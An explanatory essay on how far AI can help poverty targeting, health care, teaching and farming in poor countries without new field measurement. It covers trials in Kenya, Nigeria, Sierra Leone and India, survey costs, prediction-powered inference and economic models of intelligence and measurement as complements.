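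Phone records did slightly better in Togo, at 68.1% to 65.7%, partly because a similar budget had to cover screening about twice as many households. In Bangladesh, phone records would become the better choice if the programme had less than $4 to spend per household screened, or less than $15 if questionnaires cost a more typical $4 each. These results agree with the earlier simulations, in which better information was worth more when payments were larger. However, the benefits were calculated with a formula, not measured by asking recipients how their lives had changed.

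### An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that needs no survey of the local population. As a clinician enters a patient's symptoms, test results and treatment into the clinic's records, a large language model checks the notes. The tool shows a green signal if it finds no problem, a yellow one with advice, or a red one with a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor.

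WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool. This case shows how the tool might help, but researchers need a comparison group to know how often it does.

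Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the language model, carried out the study.

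A mostly different team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then ran a trial in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each reported problem.

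Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more. Because the AI group had more failures before adjustment and fewer after it, the trial is weak evidence of a health benefit, though it is better evidence that any benefit is not large. The tool also made no clear difference to the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

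The notes improved, as they had in the first study. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the language model.

Part of the problem may have been how clinicians used the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the warnings unjustified. A stronger model would not help much if clinicians still disregarded good advice. The trial used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so its results don't rule out larger benefits from newer ones.

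The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. With about 95 treatment failures expected in each group, chance alone could make the groups differ by up to 27. If the tool prevented one failure in six, the AI group would have about 16 fewer, which is well within that range. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. If Kenya had complete hospital and death records linked to its clinic records, researchers could follow that many patients without phoning each one.

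### Judging the same advice in Nigeria

Reviewers who read a clinician's notes cannot examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much this matters at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. The researchers also had physicians at the clinics write their own plans for the patients, and ordered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections.

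The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes, without knowing which plans were AI-assisted, preferred the assisted ones. But the physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of cases detected.

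This result weakens the Kenyan evidence based on notes. A language model and a reviewer who reads the notes later both rely on what the health worker typed. If the health worker overlooked a symptom, the model can make the plan fit the notes better without making it right for the patient. Still, the Nigerian study covered only two clinics, and it compared two plans for the same patient, so it could not show which plan would have led to a better recovery.

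### A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's primary schools average 42 pupils per teacher, and only 1% have internet access. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, by Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, describes a chatbot that teachers could use through WhatsApp on their own phones. Between April 2023 and October 2024, 469 teachers sent it 40,350 messages, asking for help with lesson plans, explanations of concepts and classroom management.

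Without a chatbot, many teachers would have had to search the web, which is expensive on a mobile connection. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), an interview with Björkegren, an average web page used about 2.5 megabytes of data and a chatbot's answer only a few kilobytes. During much of the study, an answer cost about as much as loading a page. As the models became cheaper to run, the cost of an answer fell to 98% below that of a page.

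To compare quality, the researchers recruited 25 teachers online and showed each of them ten questions, each with either the chatbot's answer or the text of a leading search result. The teachers did not know which they were reading, and they rated the chatbot's answers higher. Only 2% of the search results came from Sierra Leone, so the web had few local alternatives to the chatbot's answers.

The study shows that teachers chose to use the chatbot and that other teachers preferred its answers to web pages, but it did not measure whether pupils learned more. Researchers could find out by offering the chatbot to randomly chosen schools and testing pupils at the end of the year. In the August 2026 interview, Björkegren said there was still no "bulletproof evidence" on many questions about AI's benefits in poor countries.

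The benefits may also be uneven. Less educated teachers used the chatbot less, and Björkegren and Blumenstock report that many teachers at first could not phrase questions well enough to get useful answers. They also warn that AI systems built for rich countries may suggest digital whiteboards or slide presentations to schools that cannot afford them.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* explains that researchers combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from a European forecasting centre, with India's historical rainfall records. The forecast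 correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress north, according to *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* by PxD, a non-profit that helped deliver the messages.

The eastern state of Odisha randomised part of the programme. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks received the forecast by voice call and text message, and those in 61 other blocks received only the text. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that interviewers phoned 2,058 farmers to ask about their planting and harvests, but it gives no results. When results appear, they will show only what a voice call adds to a text message, because every group received the forecast.

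The best evidence that such forecasts can improve lives comes from an earlier trial of a forecast not described as AI. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana, India, to receive a monsoon forecast, an insurance offer or neither. A German climate institute issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, interviewers asked farmers when they expected the monsoon, returned a few weeks later to see whether that had changed, and came back after the harvest to measure investment, production and consumption.

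Farmers' responses depended on when they had expected the monsoon. Those who had expected it early learned that it would come later, and planted 22% less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those who had expected it late planted about 21% more land and spent 31% more on their farms. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all farmers who received the forecast.

Farm profits did not clearly rise in any group, and they fell by about 40% among farmers who had expected an early monsoon, although that estimate is uncertain. Some of these farmers may have earned more from other businesses, and floods that the forecast did not cover destroyed crops. The gain in food consumption is barely statistically significant and comes from a single season. An AI forecast of similar accuracy should have similar effects, but confirming this would require a trial comparing farmers who received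 it with farmers who did not.

### Why allocation needs more ground truth than advice

A ministry that gives cash to the poorest has to compare everyone who might qualify, including people who have never spoken to an official. The Togolese model could do this only because interviewers had recently measured poverty in a sample of the same population. A clinician who asks a language model about a child's fever does not need to compare the child with everyone else in the district. The model has already learned medicine from other sources, and the family and clinician supply the facts of the case. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues tested a ready-made model in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), partly because many health workers in poor countries have no patient records or data to train one on.

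Patients usually gain by telling the truth, but applicants for cash aid may not. Björkegren and Blumenstock describe an experiment in Kenya in which people learned to change how they used their smartphones when an algorithm rewarded them for it. Novissi's emergency payments gave people little time to learn this, but they would have years to do so under a permanent programme.

Good advice still depends on some facts about the population. Suppose a malaria test is right 95% of the time, whether or not the patient has malaria. If 40% of feverish patients in a district have malaria, 1,000 tests will produce 380 correct positive results and 30 false ones, so a positive result is right 93% of the time. If only 5% have malaria, there will be about 48 of each, and a positive result is right only half the time. A health worker or AI system that does not know how common malaria is in the district cannot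 tell how reliable a positive result is. One survey of the district could provide that figure for every patient, whereas a cash programme needs a separate estimate for each household.

Researchers also need ground truth to find out whether the advice helps. In the health trials, the gains looked largest when reviewers judged written notes, and small or uncertain when researchers followed patients or had physicians see them in person. Notes are easy to collect, so a health ministry could adopt a tool that improves records but does little for patients. Rare outcomes make benefits to patients harder to measure, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover with or without better advice.

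Measuring outcomes can cost far more than giving the advice. The language model in Penda's clinics cost four cents per patient, while a consumption interview in Bangladesh, where fieldwork was unusually cheap, cost about $9. Researchers need to measure only a sample, but a sample from one place may not show how well a tool works elsewhere. Penda's clinics are private and urban, with electronic records and regular quality checks. The same tool might help more in a rural public clinic where clinicians make more mistakes, or less if the clinic has no electricity, tests or medicines, and only a trial in such clinics could show which.

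## Whether AI can supply the missing measurements

Measurement is slow and expensive largely because people have to do it. If AI could do most of that work, the lack of ground truth would be temporary. Koca's *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* presents AI phone interviewers that, according to the company that sells them, can start a survey within 24 hours at less than a tenth of the usual cost. Burke, Driscoll and two colleagues are more cautious in Brookings' *How satellites and AI can fix development data problems*. They expect satellite images and machine learning to make measurement cheaper, but not to replace ground surveys entirely.

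### Where a survey's money goes

Keogh's *Developing a framework for budgeting for household surveys in developing countries* reports the budgets of child and maternal health surveys in Africa in 1999 and 2000. The table gives the overall budget shares for ten countries and a rough judgement of what AI could save.

| Part of the survey | Share of cost | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 7% | Much of the work of planning and drafting |
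| Fieldwork, including training and pilot interviews | 81% | Little if interviewers still visit, but most of it if AI phone calls can replace visits |
| Data entry and analysis | 6% | Most of it |
| Reporting | 6% | Most of it |

In a slightly larger group of countries, staff took 63% of the budget and transport 15%. In a 1999 survey in Zimbabwe, 22% of the money went on finding households that interviewers had visited two years earlier. Keogh gives no separate figure for physical measurements, such as weighing a child or testing blood, but someone has to be there to make them.

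If AI did all the preparation, data processing and reporting for free, a survey would cost 19% less. The saving could be larger where foreign experts help to run surveys. *Costing Household Surveys for Monitoring Progress Toward Ending Extreme Poverty* (Kilic, Serajuddin and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 390 surveys in 78 poor countries from 2016 to 2030 would cost $692 million to carry out, plus $253 million for technical help to statistical offices. That is about $1.8 million per survey, plus $0.65 million for the help. If AI also replaced all of that help, the total saving would be about 41% of the combined cost. Cutting the cost tenfold would require replacing the visits to households.

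The savings would also do little to make surveys larger. Yansaneh, in *An analysis of cost issues for surveys in developing and transition countries*, divides the cost into three parts:

total cost = fixed cost + (clusters × cost per cluster) + (households × cost per household)

The fixed cost covers work a team does once, such as designing the questionnaire. Each extra cluster adds travel and a new list of households, and each extra household adds an interview. AI can most easily reduce the fixed cost, but a survey needs many more clusters and households to produce figures for every district.

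Donors could have afforded far more surveys than they paid for, so cost alone does not explain why so many are missing. The full plan for the 78 countries came to about $63 million a year, or less than 0.03% of the foreign aid that rich countries gave in 2023. In 2015 the World Bank's president promised to support a survey in each of these countries every three years, but by 2026 most low- and middle-income economies still lacked a recent poverty survey. Lower prices would still help statistical offices with small budgets.

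### Estimating poverty from a shorter questionnaire

Interviewers can save time by leaving out the long questions about consumption. Analysts then estimate poverty from traits such as housing and schooling, using a model trained on an earlier survey that included those questions. This is survey-to-survey imputation, the method that missed the rise in Afghan poverty until researchers added questions about recent meals.

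*Stress Testing Survey to Survey Imputation* (Corral Rodas, Ham and colleagues, 2025) examined such failures with simulated data, for which the right answer is known. Estimates could be far off when the link between traits and consumption had changed, when the model lacked an important trait, or when the two surveys differed in design. Standard corrections, such as giving some households more weight, did not always remove the error.

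The World Bank also tested the method in an open contest, described in its paper *Best within years, wrong across years*. Participants trained models on three surveys that had measured consumption, then estimated poverty in three newer ones. They could check their models against part of the data, from 2015 to 2018, but the final test used data from 2022, after the pandemic. Many models implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. For example, a model that relied on employment would show no change if people kept their jobs while their real wages collapsed.

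Participants also had difficulty choosing between their models, and nearly half submitted a weaker one than the best they had built. Better AI might build better models, but analysts would still need recent consumption data to know which one to trust. The contest was harder than the task would be in practice, because the organisers hid the country's name. An AI system that knew the country could have looked up its wages, prices and economic growth.

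*Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) concludes from simulations and data from three countries, including Afghanistan, that improving survey questions matters more than making models more complex. It also shows that poverty rates are harder to estimate than average consumption. If half of the families with a certain kind of house lose income and the other half gain as much, their average income stays the same, but more of them may fall below the poverty line.

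Collecting the short questionnaire by phone adds another source of error. *Using Survey-to-survey Imputation for More Frequent and Lower-cost Poverty Estimates* (Yacoubou Djima, Kilic and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Malawi with about 2,000 households. The study set a poverty line that a quarter of households fell below in the first three months of the survey. In the next three months, the rate was 29.9% based on face-to-face interviews, but 12 versions of the phone-based estimate overstated the rise, putting the rate between 32.8% and 35.4%. One likely reason is that people listed more household members over the phone, which made their households look poorer.

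Dang, Carletto and Jolliffe (2024), in *Better Tracking SDG Progress with Fewer Resources?*, suggest asking a small sample of households the full consumption questions and a larger sample only the short list, both in the same survey. The model would then learn from current data instead of an old survey. This would cost less than a full survey, but a team would still have to measure some households' consumption each time.

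### AI interviewers on the phone

AI phone interviewers could save travel and wages, but only if people talk to them. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* compares human callers with an older kind of automated call, which played recorded questions, in a survey of 12,017 people a charity had helped. The automated calls had a 92% lower consent rate and cost 88 times as much per completed interview.

Language models can hold a more natural conversation. *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI* (Lang and Eskenazi, 2025) describes an AI interviewer that made 2,539 calls in Peru in November 2024 and completed 131 interviews, or 5.2%. Most of the people it called were university students, who had received a text message in advance and could win headphones by taking part. Lang and Eskenazi, who tested the system for the company that deployed it, judged that it collected answers to fixed questions nearly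 as well as human interviewers do but asked weaker follow-up questions. Human interviewers did not call a comparable group, so it is unclear how much of the low response was due to the AI.

Making more calls does not correct for differences in who answers them. Suppose 40% of people in a district are poor, and poor people are half as likely as others to complete an interview. The survey will then interview one poor person for every three others and put poverty at 25%, whether it reaches a thousand people or a million. Statisticians can adjust for this only if they know how response rates vary with poverty, which usually requires a survey that reached people in another way.

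*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a survey of 315 women with little schooling in rural India. The ten questions covered sensitive topics such as menstruation and contraception. On average, women answered 46% of the questions when a local volunteer read them aloud from a paper form, 74% when a plain automated voice asked them by phone, and 89% when a conversational AI used a local dialect, respectful forms of address and small signs of listening. Local health workers helped choose the voice and wording.

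The differences may not all be due to the AI. Maurya did not assign the methods at random, and each of the 21 volunteers handled only one method, so some volunteers may have been better at persuading women to answer. The study also counted answers without checking whether they were true. Even the AI surveys relied on volunteers for local support.

Language is another obstacle. In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon report pilots with more than half a million call attempts, but in only seven languages. Sayouti notes that general speech-recognition tools work poorly in languages with little training data. Better tools could also improve interviews conducted by people. Supervisors typically check recordings of only 5% to 10% of these interviews and often do not understand the language. An AI system that understood it could check every interview.

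AI that surveys people by phone cannot reach households without one, and in rural Togo only a third of women had a phone. Yacoubou Djima and colleagues warn that phone surveys include too many connected and better-off households, and that giving more weight to the other households surveyed is not enough to correct this.

People may also answer differently by phone. *The effect of survey mode on data quality* (Castaing, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) compared phone and in-person interviews in an experiment in rural Nigeria. The median difference across 20 outcomes was about 17%, and the World Bank's *The Future of Surveys* reports that some differences reached 63%. In Uganda, Glazerman found that people interviewed in person reported less food insecurity. But *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?* (Baseler and Chen, 2026) found few differences in average answers among Ugandan business owners,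 so the problem may depend on who is asked and what they are asked.

The systems tested in Peru and India used models well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may persuade more people to stay on the call. Koca describes a trial in Kenya that would randomly assign 800 people to a human or AI caller and compare how complete and honest their answers are. Meru University (2025) approved the study until 9 December 2026. The trial could show whether AI can replace human callers, but it would not test whether phone calls can replace visits.

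### Measuring some villages to estimate the rest

Survey teams can also save money by visiting fewer places. Gualavisi and Newhouse (2025), in *Integrating Survey and Geospatial Data for Geographical Targeting of the Poor*, simulated this for about 4,500 villages in ten poor districts of Malawi. Their method uses a partial registry, a list of households and their traits that covers only some villages:

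1. A household survey shows how consumption relates to a few easily recorded traits.
2. Officials record those traits in about 450 villages, and a model uses them to estimate each household's consumption.
3. These estimates serve as labels for a second model, which learns to predict a village's living standards from satellite and other geographic data.
4. The second model estimates living standards in the remaining 4,000 or so villages.

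The World Bank compared how well different methods ranked villages by the average consumption of their poorer half. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the partial registry scored 0.75, and the next best method, a ready-made wealth index from Meta, scored 0.20. The geographic data were already available, but the model needed labels from more villages to make good use of them.

This is strong evidence that visiting a tenth of the villages can greatly improve estimates for the rest. The size of the improvement is less certain because the benchmark was itself estimated from census records. Malawi's census does not measure consumption, so if household traits were a misleading guide to consumption, the partial registry and the benchmark could both be wrong in the same way.

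AI could also help choose which villages to visit. *Mapping on a Budget* (2025) tested ways of picking places for new labels in Togo, India and the United States when some places cost more to reach than others. Methods that spread the visits across regions almost always did best. Choosing clusters at random was also competitive, so a sophisticated selection method may add little to a simple, well-spread sample. The SAFE procedure described earlier saves visits by sending surveyors only to places that a satellite map cannot classify.

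### Assigning causes of death

After interviewers question relatives in a verbal autopsy, someone has to work out the likely cause of death. Doctors can do this, but their time is scarce, and statisticians have written algorithms to do it instead.

*LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to identify causes of death from interviews about 7,580 adults, 1,960 children and 2,438 newborns. It also combined language models with existing algorithms, and concluded that the approach could substantially improve accuracy. A language model can process a relative's own account as well as the answers to fixed questions, so it may use details that an older algorithm would leave out.

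This would save doctors' time, but interviewers would still have to find the family and ask about the death. The test also needed deaths with a known cause, which usually come from hospitals. To check the method for people who die at home, researchers would need confirmed causes for at least some of those deaths.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers hope to skip interviews by asking a language model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a 35-year-old farmer with four children. The model draws on what it learned in training about similar people. The simulated answers could help a survey team find confusing questions before fieldwork, but they don't record what any real person ate. If a harvest failed last month and no report of it reached the model, its answers cannot reflect the failure.

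Simulated data can be useful when scientists understand the process that produces the outcome. Burke and his co-authors describe models trained on simulated harvests that predicted crop yields as well as, or better than, models trained on limited field data. Those simulations relied on established knowledge of how crops grow, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a family's consumption changes when prices rise, a parent falls ill and a cousin sends money.

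A convincing test would compare a model's simulated answers with a household survey carried out in a poor country after the model's training had ended, and preferably after a crisis. The survey should cover consumption and hunger as well as opinions. Matching an older survey would be much weaker evidence, because the model might have seen the results in training.

### How a few measurements can correct many predictions

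Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a small number of labels. Analysts predict the outcome for every household, measure it in a random sample, and use the sample to estimate how wrong the predictions are on average. For a mean, the formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

The first sum covers all N households with a prediction f(X). The second covers the n households where interviewers also measured the true value Y.

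Suppose a model predicts consumption for 100,000 households and the average prediction is $3.20 per person a day. Interviewers then visit 500 random households and find that the predictions are $0.40 too high on average. The corrected estimate is $3.20 − $0.40 = $2.80.

The predictions also make the estimate more precise. If the predicted and measured households are separate samples, its variance is

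Var(f(X))/N + Var(Y − f(X))/n

With 100,000 predictions, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how much the model's errors vary, not on how much consumption varies. Suppose consumption has a standard deviation of $2 and the errors have a standard deviation of $1. The 500 interviews alone would give a margin of error of about $0.18, and the combined estimate would give $0.09. Without predictions, the same precision would take nearly 2,000 interviews.

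When predictions are plentiful, the number of interviews needed falls by the share of variation that the model explains, once its average error has been removed:

| R² of the model | Interviews needed instead of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,760 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 200 |

In the nine African countries discussed earlier, linear models explained between 12% and 50% of the variation in household consumption. Models like these would cut the number of interviews needed by between an eighth and a half. Stronger AI would cut it further if it found better predictors.

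The number of labels cannot reach zero, because analysts need some to estimate the correction. With none, analysts in the example would report $3.20 without knowing it was too high. With only four interviews, the margin of error would be about a dollar. A perfect model would need no correction, but analysts would need some new measurements to know it was perfect. Labels from an old survey are not a safe substitute, because the model's average error may have changed since, as it did in the World Bank's contest.

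The correction also applies only to the population that the sample represents. A national sample can correct the national average while leaving large errors in individual districts. Interviewing even 50 households in each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas would take 38,700 interviews, nearly as many as in the country's 2018 health survey. If fighting keeps interviewers out of some areas, interviews from safer areas may give the wrong correction for them.

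### What AI cannot supply alone

Cheaper surveys still need permission, and governments and armed groups have blocked hunger assessments for reasons unrelated to cost. Laws can also limit automated interviews. Marlar and Leon write that in some countries, including the United States, an AI interviewer may not be legally able to obtain consent, so a human might have to start the call.

An estimate from older data may be the only option in places too dangerous to visit. Dang and colleagues give the example of South Sudan, whose latest full poverty data were 15 years old when they wrote in 2024. The World Bank estimates poverty there from a more recent survey that asked fewer questions. This estimate may be better than nothing, but its accuracy is hard to judge until interviewers can safely measure consumption again.

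Countries also need trained staff. According to the World Bank, 21 of the poor countries eligible for its cheapest loans and grants had collected usable poverty data since 2021, and 15 of those had the Bank's help in building up their statistical systems. AI could do some of the work of foreign advisers, but a statistical office would still need people who can find a remote household, gain a family's trust and measure a child correctly. Yansaneh warns that even a country with excellent survey teams can gradually lose them.

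Honest answers are harder to get when money depends on them. Mexico's social development ministry used a household questionnaire to decide who qualified for benefits, and some families hid possessions or income. *Applying Machine Learning Methods to Enhance the Distribution of Social Services* (2017) reports that officials had checked the answers at home for only 409,000 of the 6.8 million households that completed the questionnaire. An AI system could flag suspicious answers in all 6.8 million questionnaires, but it would have to learn from those home visits which answers were false, and officials would need to visit more families to check the answers it flagged.

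## Economic models and forecasts of AI's effect on poor countries

AI and household visits may be economic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei explains the "marginal returns to intelligence" with the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. He asks which other inputs will run short once AI has made intelligence abundant.

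### Amodei's forecasts for health and poverty

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. As an example of missing data, he says particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects most of these limits to weaken over time as AI helps people find ways around them.

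Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He answers that AI will work as a biologist does, designing experiments, directing robots or human assistants to run them, and inventing new ways to measure. Much past progress came from new measurement tools, such as better microscopes and genome sequencing. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because experiments on cells and animals take time.

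He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and depend on what people decide. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He puts output per person in Sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a year. Ten years of growth at 20% would raise that to about $12,400, close to China's level when he wrote.

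He names corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments among the obstacles for poor countries, but not a lack of household surveys. Yet an AI system advising a finance minister would need reliable statistics, and Ghana's GDP figures once missed more than a third of the economy.

Nobody can test Amodei's forecasts yet, because they begin when an AI system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He thought this could happen as early as 2026. He calls the forecasts guesses and describes himself as an informed amateur in development economics. He also runs a company that would profit from such AI.

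### A model with intelligence and measurement

A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Let I be the amount of intelligence, M the amount of measurement and Y the result, such as the benefit a cash programme brings to poor families:

Y = [½I^ρ + ½M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and neither input can make up for a severe shortage of the other. If ρ is positive, the elasticity is above 1 and enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

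With ρ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/I + 1/M). If M stays at 1, then 1/I shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, so Y approaches 2 but never exceeds it. With ρ = ½, the elasticity is 2 and the formula becomes Y = (½√I + ½√M)². If I is 100 and M is 1, Y is 5.5², or about 30, and it keeps rising as intelligence grows.

The last column of the table shows what happens if measurement also improves, but more slowly than intelligence.

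| Intelligence (I) | ρ = −1, M stays at 1 | ρ = ½, M stays at 1 | ρ = −1, M grows as √I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 | 4.81 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 | 18.2 |
| 10,000 | Just under 2 | 2,550 | 198 |

With ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2M, so it rises as measurement improves. Better measurement also adds more when intelligence is abundant. Doubling M from 1 to 2 adds 0.33 to the result when I is 1, but 1.94 when I is 100. Anyone who believes in the ceiling therefore has a reason to spend more on surveys as AI improves.

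The model's units are arbitrary, so it cannot measure how near any country is to a ceiling. Intelligence is also not a single quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI software, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could grow quickly while the broad ones lag.

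### Whether intelligence can replace measurement

There appears to be no published estimate of ρ for intelligence and field measurement. The nearest evidence is research into how easily capital can replace labour, which mostly gives elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this research to justify assuming an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks that make up the American economy. If the same values applied to intelligence and measurement, the ceiling with M = 1 would be about 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3, 2 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.7. Economists could therefore agree that the two inputs are complements and still disagree widely about how much AI would achieve.

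Jones and Tonetti also look at what happened when computing power became abundant. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing power became so cheap that total payments for it grew more slowly than the economy, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. In the two-input model with I = 100 and M = 1, intelligence would earn about 1% of income if ρ were −1, but 91% if ρ were ½.

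Such estimates can change completely depending on how an input is defined. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' labour. It found an elasticity of 2.58 when it used total research computing power, and about zero when it used the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models. The first result suggests that researchers can easily make up for scarce computing power, and the second suggests that they cannot do so at all.

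Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between modest and dramatic growth forecasts to disagreement over whether the scarcest input will hold back the rest. Economists tend to expect that it will, and many AI researchers do not.

How much missing measurement limits AI seems to vary by task for poverty and hunger. In Afghanistan and Bangladesh, adding the right questions helped a lot more than changing the algorithm, which barely helped, as one would expect if intelligence and measurement were complements. The crisis models lost only a little accuracy without a previous hunger assessment, which is evidence that other records can sometimes replace a missing one. The clinical assistant in Nairobi needed no local survey to give advice, though its benefit to patients remains uncertain.

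### How fast measurement can grow

Besides making surveys cheaper, AI could help pay for them through economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues' analysis includes the possibility that AI raises output and some of the extra money goes into collecting data that would otherwise run short. But donors have left surveys unfunded that they could afford, so a richer world would not necessarily collect the missing data.

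The research organisation Forethought is more optimistic. Its article *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. The article considers a period when AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating rate. Current systems need huge amounts of data to learn a task, but Forethought expects this process to produce systems that can learn from as few examples as people need, or fewer. If 1,000 people in every job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each one to learn from.

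This argument applies well to skills. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would reduce learning error. It could pick up a local language from fewer recordings, or work out from a few hundred interviews how housing relates to consumption in a new district. But AI can't learn how much a family consumes this month and keep reusing the answer, as it could with a skill. Someone has to collect that information, and it soon goes out of date, as the phone data in Togo did.

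A lack of training data and slow fieldwork also delay progress in different ways. Suppose successive advances in AI would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and a lack of training data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose instead that each round of a food programme needs three months of fieldwork to find out who is hungry. If AI cut the rest of the work from 12 months to 6 and then 3, the rounds would take 15, 9 and 6 months. However fast AI became, no round could take less than three months unless the fieldwork became faster.

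Commercial incentives may not improve the measurement of poverty and hunger. Forethought expects AI companies to offer high prices for business data and competition to push reluctant firms into using AI. But data on a poor family's consumption is worth much less to a company, and a government that blocks a hunger survey faces no similar competitive pressure to allow it.

### Other scarce inputs in poor countries

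AI would need more than surveys. Björkegren argues in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) that the returns to intelligence will be lower in many poor countries because reliable electricity, digital records and experienced knowledge workers are scarcer there. A company can use data centres abroad, but it will be harder for AI to understand and act in markets, clinics and schools that keep no structured records. He calls such economies "less digitally legible" and wants governments to make them more legible.

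Digital records differ from ground truth. A clinic with good patient files can use AI even if nobody has surveyed its district, but detailed phone records may not show which households are poor.

The shortage of knowledge workers may be just as important. Managers, technicians and professionals make up less than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 41% in rich ones. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to existing knowledge jobs, and poor countries have fewer of these jobs. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists would do much for small farms, because other things hold farming back.

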